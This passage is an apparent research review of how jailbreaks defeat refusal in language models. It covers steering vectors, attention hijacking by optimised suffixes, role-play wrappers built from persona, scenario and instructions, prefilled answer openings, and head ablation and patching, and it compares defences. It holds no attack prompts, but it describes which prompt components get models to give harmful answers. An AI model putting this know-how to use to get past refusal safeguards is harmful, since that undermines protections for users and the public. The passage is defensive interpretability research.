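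Ball and colleagues' random vectors instead stopped some jailbreaks. Together, the two experiments suggest that a large random edit can make a model answer some requests it would otherwise refuse, and can stop some jailbreaks that would otherwise work.

Steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusal much more than random noise does. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards the trait "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple attacks. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar effect for vectors that make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON. The researchers derived these vectors from harmless data only, and developers might use similar ones to make a product more useful. The steered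 models were less likely to begin with a refusal phrase, and their internal states for harmful prompts moved closer to those for harmless prompts.

That movement resembles harmfulness suppression, even though the prompts were unchanged. It also makes steering experiments on jailbreaks harder to interpret. If a vector for JSON formatting makes a model answer harmful requests, a jailbreak vector doing the same is not enough to show that it captures what is special about jailbreaks.

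A random vector is also sometimes too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a task's own vector with other vectors of the same length, in experiments on simple tasks rather than refusal. Higher scores mean a stronger effect on the answer. In a Llama model, the task's own vector scored 0.824 and four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect was specific. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector scored 0.544 and a random vector scored 0.175, but three vectors with some structure, such as those from other tasks, scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The effect in Qwen was therefore not specific, although a comparison with the random vector alone would have suggested that it was.

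The equivalent control for jailbreaks would be a vector of the same length computed from harmless changes to a prompt, such as a role-play wrapper that doesn't get harmful answers. A researcher could subtract it from the model's activations during successful jailbreaks. If this stopped them nearly as well as subtracting Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors did, their result would be weaker evidence that those vectors capture something specific to jailbreaks.

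### Why steering does not show how a prompt works

Removing a direction makes a model stop refusing, but this does not show that jailbreaks work by suppressing that direction, because a jailbreak could stop refusal in another way. The usual argument from steering to jailbreaks is therefore invalid, since it infers the same mechanism from the same effect.

Removing the refusal direction would very probably make Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests without any attack, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' experiments on related models. But this does not show that jailbreaks work by removing the refusal signal. *HARC* measured PAIR prompts that got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B despite a strong refusal signal, and if the measurements are right, those prompts cannot have worked that way. The DAN prompts did lower the signal, so this explanation may be correct for some attacks and wrong for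 others.

Steering also can't identify a unique direction. Suppose that refusal depends only on the first of two numbers in a model's vector. Adding (4, 0) and adding (4, 7) then have the same effect on refusal, although the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.5. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this in general form. For small edits, the model's output scores change roughly in proportion to the edit:

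o ≈ o_0 + a J v

Here o_0 is the scores without steering, v is the steering vector, a is its strength, and the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the residual stream. If some vector w satisfies J w = 0, then adding v + w gives the same output as adding v, so a researcher who looks only at the output cannot tell which of the two the model normally uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they extracted one vector as the difference in means and another as the direction along which the model's internal vectors varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either one gave similar scores for the trait. The vectors in the −0.54 pair point in partly opposite directions, so the scores may have been similar because neither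 vector had much effect at the strength used. The experiment didn't include refusal, where steering has much larger effects. The argument doesn't depend on this experiment, as long as directions with little effect on the output exist.

The size of the edit also matters. Directional ablation sets the refusal signal to zero, and steering often pushes it further than any ordinary prompt would. Suppose the signal is 10 for a plain harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, and an attack lowers it to 7. If the model answers when ablation lowers the signal to 0, we still don't know whether 7 is low enough for it to answer.

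Marshall and colleagues' corrected ablation sets the signal to a reference value instead of zero, and researchers could use the same edit to test what causes a jailbreak. In one test, they would run the plain harmful request with the signal set to the value it has when the same request is inside the attack. If the model answers, a drop of that size is enough to cause the jailbreak. In the reverse test, they would run the attack with the signal set to its value in the plain request. If the model refuses again, the jailbreak depends on the drop. If it still answers, the attack has some other way around refusal. The edit is easiest at the answer-start tokens, which are the same in both prompts.

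The model should still answer matched harmless requests inside the same attack when p comes from those requests without the attack. Shifting activations by the same amount along other directions would provide a control that random vectors alone don't. The comparison should also include attempts in which the same attack failed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues copied what attention heads write at the answer-start tokens from successful suffix attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Because the copied values came from real prompts, the researchers did not have to choose how strong to make the edit. But the edit replaces everything the heads write at those tokens, so it shows where the relevant information is without identifying which direction carries it.

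## Evidence from attention patterns

If the attention hijacking explanation is right, then during a successful attack, heads at the tokens where the answer starts should attend less to the harmful request and more to the added text. This is easy to check because a transformer computes an explicit weight for every token that a head attends to, but it is harder to show that a change in these weights makes the model comply.

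### How a head can miss a request in plain view

Consider one attention head at the last answer-start token. Suppose that the request has ten tokens, each with a score of 2, that a suffix adds twenty tokens, each with a score of 0, and that the head ignores everything else. The softmax function turns a score of 2 into exp(2) = 7.39 and a score of 0 into exp(0) = 1, so the request's share of the attention is

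(10 × 7.39) / (10 × 7.39 + 20 × 1) = 73.9 / 93.9 = 79%

If the suffix tokens have a score of 3 instead, each counts for exp(3) = 20.1, and the share falls to

73.9 / (73.9 + 20 × 20.1) = 16%

The request's scores are the same in both cases, and its attention weight falls only because the suffix gets more. There are twice as many suffix tokens as request tokens, so they get half the attention at a score of about 1.3, which is lower than the request's.

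A long enough text can have the same effect even if none of its tokens has a high score. With 1,000 extra tokens at a score of 0, the request's share of attention would be 7%. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that very long harmless reasoning draws a model's attention away from a harmful request and weakens the refusal signal, an effect they call refusal dilution.

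### One suffix in a small Qwen model

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the model's activation vectors had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when the request was alone or followed by a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

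To find the source of the drop, they projected the output of each attention head and MLP onto the refusal direction, which measures how much each one directly adds to the refusal signal. They then examined the eight heads that added most on harmful requests without a suffix. With the optimised suffix, these heads added much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes had far less effect on their contributions or their attention.

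The random suffixes are a valuable control, but the fall in the heads' output is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose these heads because they write most of the refusal signal, so the heads' output would probably fall whenever the signal disappeared. The attention shift is the more important finding, but the researchers did not edit the attention weights to test whether the shift caused the fall in output. They also note that they studied only one model and one suffix.

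### Suffixes that dominate the answer-start tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffixes on a much larger scale. They used GCG to generate 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for one harmful request, and tested them all on 741 requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

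One study took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and used attention knockout in every layer to stop one later stretch of text at a time from attending to the jailbreak suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed when this was done to the tokens that mark the start of the answer, but only some failed when it was done to the first words of the reply.

The suffix does more at the answer-start tokens than make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Qi and colleagues' account would predict that the rest of the reply follows from that opening, so the researchers supplied an agreeing opening themselves and repeated the knockout. For most suffixes, cutting the route to the answer-start tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

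The patching experiment used 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. Copying attention outputs from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks work. The failed prompts kept their own suffixes, so the copied outputs alone caused the change. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly further.

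These experiments are good evidence that suffixes work through the answer-start tokens, but they don't show that suffixes work by displacing the request. Knockout removes the suffix's content and, because the weights still sum to one, also redistributes its weight to the rest of the prompt. The results would look the same if the suffix's content pushed the model towards compliance without taking anything from the request. A suffix might do this by acting on heads like those Deng and colleagues found, which promote continuation.

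Ben-Tov and colleagues measured displacement separately, with what they call a dominance score. Let Y be the total output of a layer's attention heads at the last answer-start token, and let c be the part of Y that comes from one stretch of the prompt. The dominance of that stretch is

D = (c · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all the stretches add up to one. For example, if the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix contributes (3, −1), then Y = (4, 0), so the request has a dominance of 4/16 = 0.25 and the suffix has 12/16 = 0.75. Unlike a raw attention weight, this score accounts for what the heads copy, so a token with a large weight but a tiny value vector would have almost no dominance.

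The researchers compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, an insistent demand for a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak instruction. They added each, at similar lengths, to the same 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any of the others, and the request's dominance was much lower. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The handwritten instruction was much less dominant than the GCG suffixes, which suggests that the extreme form of hijacking is specific to optimised suffixes.

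More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation between a suffix's universality and its average dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 (350 suffixes) and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 1.5B (100 suffixes). There was no such correlation in the first and last layers of Gemma 2. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, so dominance leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained.

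Even among attempts that the model refused, suffixes that work on more requests took over more of the answer-start tokens. This suggests that dominance isn't merely a by-product of the model's decision to answer. These refusals also show that strong hijacking doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

The researchers' repair ranks the contributions from the user's prompt to the answer-start tokens by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1. It doesn't require identifying a suffix in the prompt, so it runs on harmless prompts too. The researchers tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the repair. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, the percentage of 805 harmless instructions on which a judge model prefers the tested model's reply to an older OpenAI model's.

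| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one percentage point or less. This small drop suggests that the repair does not simply break the model. However, almost any disturbance might stop an optimised suffix from working. A control that reduced a random 1% of the contributions by the same factor would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the largest.

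### Attention slipping across attacks

Hu and colleagues claim more broadly that attention moves away from the request under several kinds of jailbreak. They first tracked this during GCG optimisation on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 100 harmful requests and 60-token suffixes. In Gemma 2 9B, the median head kept about 80% of its original attention to the request at the start of the optimisation and about 30% at the end. Suffix length stayed constant, so it can't explain the drop.

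The other two attacks were AutoDAN and one that places a series of invented question-and-answer exchanges before the request. Both are hard to trace from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen parts of the attack text with the letter "x", varying the share from none to all. The less they replaced, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

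This is weaker evidence than the GCG result. Fluent text may well draw more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it is part of a jailbreak. Harmless text of the same length and style would have been a better comparison. The researchers also included every head in every layer, and most heads probably have little to do with refusal.

Their repair, attention sharpening, divides the scores within the user's prompt by a temperature T below one and keeps the total weight there the same. This returns attention to the request only if the request tokens scored higher than the suffix tokens. In the example above, if the request tokens score 2 and the suffix tokens 1.5, sharpening with T = 0.4 raises the request's share from 45% to 64%. But if the suffix tokens score 3, the same sharpening lowers the share from 16% to 4%. Hu and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest that the model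 would then lose track of the request altogether and fail to give a harmful answer on the topic, which also defeats the attack.

They tested sharpening on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, drawn from GCG, AutoDAN, the invented-exchange attack and PAIR, so the attack success rate without sharpening was 100%. The win rate in the table is from AlpacaEval.

| Model | Attack success after sharpening | Win rate before | Win rate after |
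|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

On average, about half the attacks still worked, and the win rate fell by 2.4 points. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but lowered the win rate further. Some of the attacks may have failed by chance, since the models sample their replies and a prompt that worked once may not work again. The table pools four kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether sharpening helps against those that surround or reword the request.

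The researchers also ran GCG against models with the sharpening already applied. Averaged over the four models, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2, compared with 42% without sharpening. Most of the drop came from the more vulnerable models. The success rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5 7B at the lowest temperature, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues weaken the largest contributions, while Hu and colleagues do almost the opposite and make large weights larger. If a suffix takes most of the attention, the first repair should help and the second should make things worse, but both reduced attack success. Both could still be restoring attention to the request, because the models differ in size, the suffixes differ in length, and heads may differ in which tokens they favour. But at least one may work by disrupting the suffix's effect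 in some other way. Neither group reports how often the repaired model refused and how often it gave a useless answer.

### Heads that refusal depends on

Hijacking could defeat refusal only if refusal depends on which tokens some heads attend to. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested this without any jailbreak. They disabled one head at a time and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request. An intact chat model nearly always starts to refuse such requests, so a large change suggests that the head supports refusal.

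Researchers have disabled heads in two ways. One shrinks the value vectors, so the head writes almost nothing. The other shrinks the queries or keys, which brings all the attention scores close to zero and makes the weights nearly equal. At the nth token of the prompt, each token so far gets a weight of about 1/n. The head still writes at about full strength, but it writes an average over all the text up to that point. Attention sharpening with a very high temperature would also make the weights nearly equal.

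Equalising the attention weights of the highest-scoring head raised the average share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B. In both models, this weakened refusal more than shrinking the head's output did. A head that attends to the wrong text therefore seems to be worse for refusal than one that contributes nothing, perhaps because the rest of the model can partly make up for a missing signal, whereas a wrong signal disrupts it.

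This fits attention hijacking well, because a hijacked head also keeps writing while it attends to the wrong text. It also makes it plausible that a shift in a few heads could be enough, although the most influential head may differ between requests. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues disabled a single head chosen for a whole set of requests, which raised the rate to 72%.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Suppressing 8 to 21 heads raised attack success from 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and to 83.7% in Llama 2, while suppressing 20 random heads in Llama 2 gave about 10%. Other heads still represented the harm under attack, as refusal suppression predicts. The paper does not claim that real attacks work only through the suppressed heads. Suppressing them shows that a model can fail in this way, but a jailbreak may leave those heads unaffected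 and defeat refusal elsewhere in the model.

### Whether attention weights show the cause

An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so in a transformer with causal attention it doesn't change the request tokens' vectors, including their value vectors. If a head at the answer-start tokens copies less from the request when the suffix is present, it must be giving the request less attention weight. The distance between the request and the reply can also affect attention scores, and comparing against a random suffix of the same length controls for this.

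But a head that attends less to the request and more to the end of the suffix may still copy the information that the request is harmful, because the suffix's tokens also attend to the request and their vectors can contain information from it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the harm signal nearly always survives at the last token of successful suffix attacks. If the head does copy this information, a fall in the request's attention weight would overstate how much the model has lost.

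The shift in attention may also be an effect of an earlier change. A head's query at the answer-start token depends on everything the earlier layers have written there, so if those layers have already shifted the model towards answering, later layers may attend differently. *DETAM* (2025), which proposes a defence, found that the five heads most sensitive to jailbreaks gave the harmful request much less attention when the instructions emphasised usefulness than when they emphasised safety. Attention to the request thus depends partly on the goal the instructions emphasise. Ben-Tov and colleagues' result for refused prompts is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that compliance produces the hijacking, but it covers only suffixes.

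*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) most directly challenges the explanation that jailbreaks succeed by shifting attention to the wrapper around a request. It measured how attention divides between the wrapper and the request inside it. Attention consistently shifted towards harmful wrappers, but by the same amount whether or not the model complied. If this shift determined the outcome, it should be larger when the model complies. However, the measure is coarse and could miss a change in the few attention heads that matter.

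The researchers also edited attention directly, by biasing the scores of selected heads or by multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. These edits had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even in heads whose complete removal reduced compliance with harmful requests and left most harmless behaviour intact. The results suggest that these heads carry something that helps the jailbreak, but give little support to the idea that moving attention back to the request would restore refusal.

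A more informative edit would separate two effects of a suffix, which draws attention away from the request and also influences the model through its own content. A researcher could raise the attention scores of the request's tokens until the request had the same share of attention as under a random suffix, while leaving the relative weights within the suffix unchanged. If the model then refused, the loss of attention to the request would be the cause of the jailbreak, but if it still answered, much of the effect would come from the suffix's content.

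### Role-play and persuasion

A role-play wrapper leaves the request intact but usually puts text on both sides of it, so it can draw attention away from the request, as a suffix can. Unlike a suffix, the text before the request also changes the vectors at the request's own tokens, so a head that attends to the request as usual may copy different information from it. A study that looks only at attention weights would miss this.

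This idea is hard to apply to persuasion attacks, because the attacker rewrites the request and may spread its harmful meaning over the whole prompt, leaving no separate stretch of text that could receive too little attention from the heads. Measuring the request's share of attention would require deciding which words express the harm, and the result could depend on that choice. Hu and colleagues included PAIR's prompts when they tested sharpening, but they measured attention only for GCG, AutoDAN and the invented exchanges.

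*JailbreakLens* (2024), which seems to be an earlier version of the study by He and colleagues, found that every type of jailbreak it tested weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement, to different degrees. This does not show that all the attacks produce these effects by shifting attention, because an attention head can also output less of the refusal signal when the content of the text it attends to has changed.

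In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared average attention maps for jailbreak and harmless prompts in three instruction-tuned models and found small, localised differences, with no general disruption. The jailbreaks were mainly persona and role-play prompts, and none used optimised suffixes. The researchers then tried to block jailbreaks by skipping the parts of the model whose internal states most resembled those for jailbreak prompts. Skipping the outputs of whole layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal replies. Skipping only attention outputs blocked 61 jailbreaks, and 92 harmless prompts got normal replies.

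The gap suggests that much of what makes these prompts work lies outside attention. But the model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developer had removed its refusal safeguards, and the researchers counted broken or incoherent replies as blocked attacks. The experiment therefore measures how easily each edit disrupts a harmful answer, and provides little evidence about whether role-play hides a request from the attention heads that support refusal.

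### Models without attention

Some language models have no attention heads at all, which allows a different kind of test. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a state of fixed size in each layer and updates it at every token:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, h_t is the state after that token, and A is a learned matrix that stays fixed after training. The step size Δ_t and the matrix B_t depend on the token. If A were the number −1, a token with a step size of 0.1 would preserve 90% of the old state, and one with a step size of 2 only 14%. Twenty tokens with a step size of 0.1 would together also preserve 14%. A suffix could therefore crowd out a request here too, by overwriting it in the state.

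Kadali and Papalexakis included a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters among the eight they studied. As in the transformers, a simple classifier could distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal states, starting in the early layers. This is weak evidence about why jailbreaks succeed, because that Mamba model has no refusal training and the classifier may be detecting the unusual style of jailbreak prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis also say that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate need not be a cause of the jailbreak.

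Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, provide better evidence because they tested models that do refuse. They found a direction that controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. They also rotated the refusal direction from a Llama model into Falcon-Mamba's space, and removing it there made Falcon-Mamba answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The rotation was the same for all vectors and could not create a new direction to fit the target. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, which uses a different recurrent design.

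Jailbreaks also work on models without attention heads. In Falcon-Mamba, an attack that prescribes the opening of the reply succeeded on 98% of prompts when no defence was used. Attention heads can't be necessary for that attack to succeed, so attention hijacking in its literal form can't be the general explanation of jailbreaks. It could still explain why suffix attacks work on transformers, since prescribing the opening may work for a different reason, which is that the first words of a reply strongly influence the rest.

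Without the defence, an optimised suffix succeeded on 15% of prompts in Falcon-Mamba. This is within the range Hu and colleagues found for GCG on undefended transformers, from 11% in Llama 3.1 8B to 63% in Qwen2.5 7B, but the two studies ran their attacks differently. To test fairly whether suffixes depend on attention, researchers would need to run the same optimisation on a transformer and a state-space model with similar safety training, and measure how much information about the request remains in the state after the suffix.

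## Evidence from swapping and disabling model parts

Researchers disable individual heads and MLPs, or replace their outputs with those from another run, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Attention weights can't show this, because they only show which tokens a head attends to. These experiments are also the most direct test of competing computation, which predicts that some parts of the model push towards refusal while others push towards something else.

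### Two ways for refusal to lose

Suppose the model's last layer gives a score of 4 to the first token of a refusal and a score of 2 to the first token of an answer, and ignore all other tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into a probability of refusal of

exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) = 88%

An attack could raise the answer's score to 6 and leave the refusal's score alone, which gives

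54.6 / (54.6 + 403.4) = 12%

Or it could lower the refusal's score to 0 and leave the answer's score alone, which gives

1 / (1 + 7.4) = 12%

The model complies equally often whether the answer's score rises or the refusal's score falls. In the first case, the refusal signal forms but the answer outweighs it, as only competing computation predicts. In the second, the signal hardly forms, as refusal suppression predicts. Lowering the answer's score by 4 points brings the probability of refusal back to 88% in both cases. So if a researcher disables a part that favours the answer and the model refuses again, the result fits both explanations. Telling them apart also requires measuring the refusal signal.

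### What role-play leaves of the harm signal

Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play attacks by measuring and editing models' internal signals. They took 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a matched benign request for each. They used four role-play wrappers, which present a request as part of a threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Without a wrapper, the four models they tested refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. Role-play cut these rates to 0–10%, averaged over the wrappers.

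The researchers then asked how much of the internal difference between harmful and benign requests survives inside a wrapper. Let r be the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones without role-play, and let d be the same difference with role-play. The score is

s = (d · r) / (r · r)

It is 1 if role-play leaves the difference unchanged and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction. With r = (4, 0) and d = (0.5, 1),

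s = (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 2 / 16 = 0.125

so an eighth of the difference survives. The second coordinate of d adds nothing, because it is perpendicular to r. In this example d is 28% as long as r and has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with it, and the product of the two is again 0.125. The real figures for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench were close to this at the answer-start tokens, where the difference kept 29% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47. At the request's own tokens it kept 99% of its length, with a cosine similarity of 0.81.

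The table shows the range of scores across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B in the last quarter of the layers. It covers only harmful requests that each model refused without the role-play wrapper, and separates those it stopped refusing with the wrapper from those it still refused.

| Benchmark and outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score at the answer-start tokens |
|---|---|---|
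| AdvBench, no longer refused | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, no longer refused | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The score at the request is about the same for successful and failed attacks, but the score at the answer-start tokens is clearly lower for successful ones. This pattern fits refusal suppression well and is evidence against harmfulness suppression for these prompts. Ball and colleagues did not make this comparison with failed attacks.

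Some of the "still refused" groups are tiny. Under one wrapper, Llama refused only 4 of 457 requests. But the gap at the answer-start tokens remained when the researchers counted only wrappers with at least 20 refusals. In every model except Gemma, the unwrapped prompts also contained a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern without this difference.

A more serious doubt is whether the low score reflects a loss specific to harm. A long wrapper adds much more text for the answer-start tokens to attend to, so it might shrink every difference between requests at those tokens, including harmfulness. Comparing two harmless topics inside the same wrapper would test this. Part of the contrast between the two positions also follows from the architecture, since text after the request cannot change the request's own vectors.

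### How the pieces of a role-play prompt combine

Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario that frames the request, and instructions on the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 request pairs. The table gives averages over three models, both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The remaining replies, such as off-topic ones, were neither refusals nor harmful.

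| Pieces present | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

Alone, the pieces raise the rate of harmful answers by about 4, 5 and 13 points. If these effects added up, the rate with the full wrapper would be about 36%, but it is 80%. This fits a refusal threshold, where each piece weakens the refusal signal a little and the model answers once the signal is low enough. It also fits a competition in which the pieces jointly make another behaviour more likely.

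Combining a persona with a scenario leaves almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with instructions, but the scenario and instructions produce harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. Whether a model refuses and whether it gives a harmful answer are therefore partly separate, and a study that counts only refusals won't measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

These figures depend on an automated judge, which marked about 16% of the replies as uncertain. In the researchers' worst-case check on all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions still increased harmful answers, as did adding the instructions to the scenario. The finding that the two reinforce each other did not hold in that check.

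### Edits that bring refusal back under role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues' repair adds the missing difference r − d back at the answer-start tokens. In Llama, it restored refusal on 100% of the requests for every wrapper, but this required adding 1.5 to 2 times the missing amount, more than role-play had removed. The researchers also computed the difference from the same requests they tested it on, and they describe this part as exploratory. In Qwen3-14B, the repair raised refusals by 99.2 points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military briefing.

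A second set of edits moved the answer-start vectors towards their average in prompts missing one piece of the wrapper. The researchers applied the same edit to the benign requests, in prompts with the scenario and the instructions but no persona. The table shows the effect of removing the scenario in this way.

| Model | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Rise in refusals of benign requests (points) |
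|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.7 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.2 | 0.3 |

The more an edit reduced harmful answers, the more it made the model refuse benign requests. In Gemma, the edit seems to have switched on refusal in general. It did not restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. However, some of the new refusals may have been justified. Even before the edit, 32% to 43% of the replies to wrapped benign requests contained harmful content, because the wrappers themselves ask for material about attacks.

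To find which parts of the model produce these effects, the researchers swapped the outputs of single components in Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench requests in the security-exercise wrapper, again without the persona. At the answer-start tokens, they replaced the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with the outputs those heads produce for the same request without the scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). In their steering runs, the same kind of prompt got harmful answers to 71.7% of requests before any edit, so the swap seems to have prevented most of the successful attacks. Swapping random groups of three heads from the same layer that excluded the selected heads did not have this effect.

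For the instructions, swapping the MLP in layer 10 had the largest single effect, lowering harmful answers by 33.3 points. Swapping three heads in layer 12 lowered them by 29.5 points. On a smaller set of 32 requests, swapping the MLP alone lowered harmful answers by 40.6 points, swapping the heads alone by 34.4, and swapping both by 53.1. The combined fall is larger than either alone but smaller than their sum, so the effects partly overlap.

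The reverse swaps had much smaller effects. Inserting the scenario's version of the layer 15 outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, and the equivalent swap for the layer 12 heads raised them by 1.2 points. Much of the scenario's effect therefore depends on the three heads in layer 15, but their output alone is not enough to reproduce it.

What these heads compute remains unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish prompts that tell the model to act out an activity from prompts that tell it to analyse one. Copying outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second changed the rate of harmful answers, but so did copying between two wordings of the instruction to analyse. Resetting the layer 12 heads to their original outputs did not change the effect of the MLP swap, so the MLP does not seem to work through those heads.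 The researchers conclude that they have shown causal influence but have not identified a pathway.

A smaller reservation is that 230 of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier analyses in the project, so the test was not fully independent. Another is that a language model labelled the replies and humans did not check a representative sample of its labels, although at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to change to erase the effect of the three heads.

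### Heads for refusing and heads for continuing

Deng and colleagues looked for two opposed groups of attention heads. Their attack pairs a harmful request with the opening words of an answer. The model usually refuses if those words are inside the user's turn, but it is much more likely to continue the answer if they come after the marker that ends the turn, because they then act as a prefilled answer.

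The researchers used path patching on 100 samples to measure how much each head in Llama 2 7B Chat contributes to the difference between the two prompts. Only a few heads contributed much, mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Their description of this step is inconsistent, because the patching direction they give would assign the highest score to a head that does nothing. They probably patched the other way. They then disabled each of the ten highest-scoring heads and sorted them by the effect on attack success.

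The table shows attack success rates (%) for groups of three heads in Llama 2. MaliciousInstruct is another public set of harmful requests.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads disabled | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Continuation heads disabled | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Random heads disabled | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
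| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

Amplifying a head to five times its normal output has large effects, but no ordinary prompt does this, so disabling a head better shows what it contributes during the attack. Disabling the three continuation heads stopped between a quarter and a third of the successful attacks. Since the rest still worked, other parts of the model must also promote the answer, or take over when these heads are missing.

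The researchers defined the two groups of heads by their effect on attack success, so without the random heads as a control, the finding that safety heads reduce attack success would be nearly true by definition. The groups' names are harder to justify. A head whose removal lowers attack success might help the model continue any text, or it might carry something that matters only for harmful answers. The competing-computation explanation requires the first possibility, because it holds that an ordinary skill overrides refusal.

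One of their experiments bears on this. At each step they ran the model normally, with safety heads amplified and with continuation heads amplified, and combined the resulting token scores:

z = z_normal + a (z_safety − z_continuation)

If the continuation heads were important for other abilities, subtracting their influence should damage those abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting it lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from 36% to 9%, and lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 61.6%. Doing the same with random heads also lowered the IFEval score, to 65.1%, but barely changed attack success. Most of the drop in the IFEval score therefore comes from the procedure itself, and there is little sign that the continuation heads matter much for following instructions in general.

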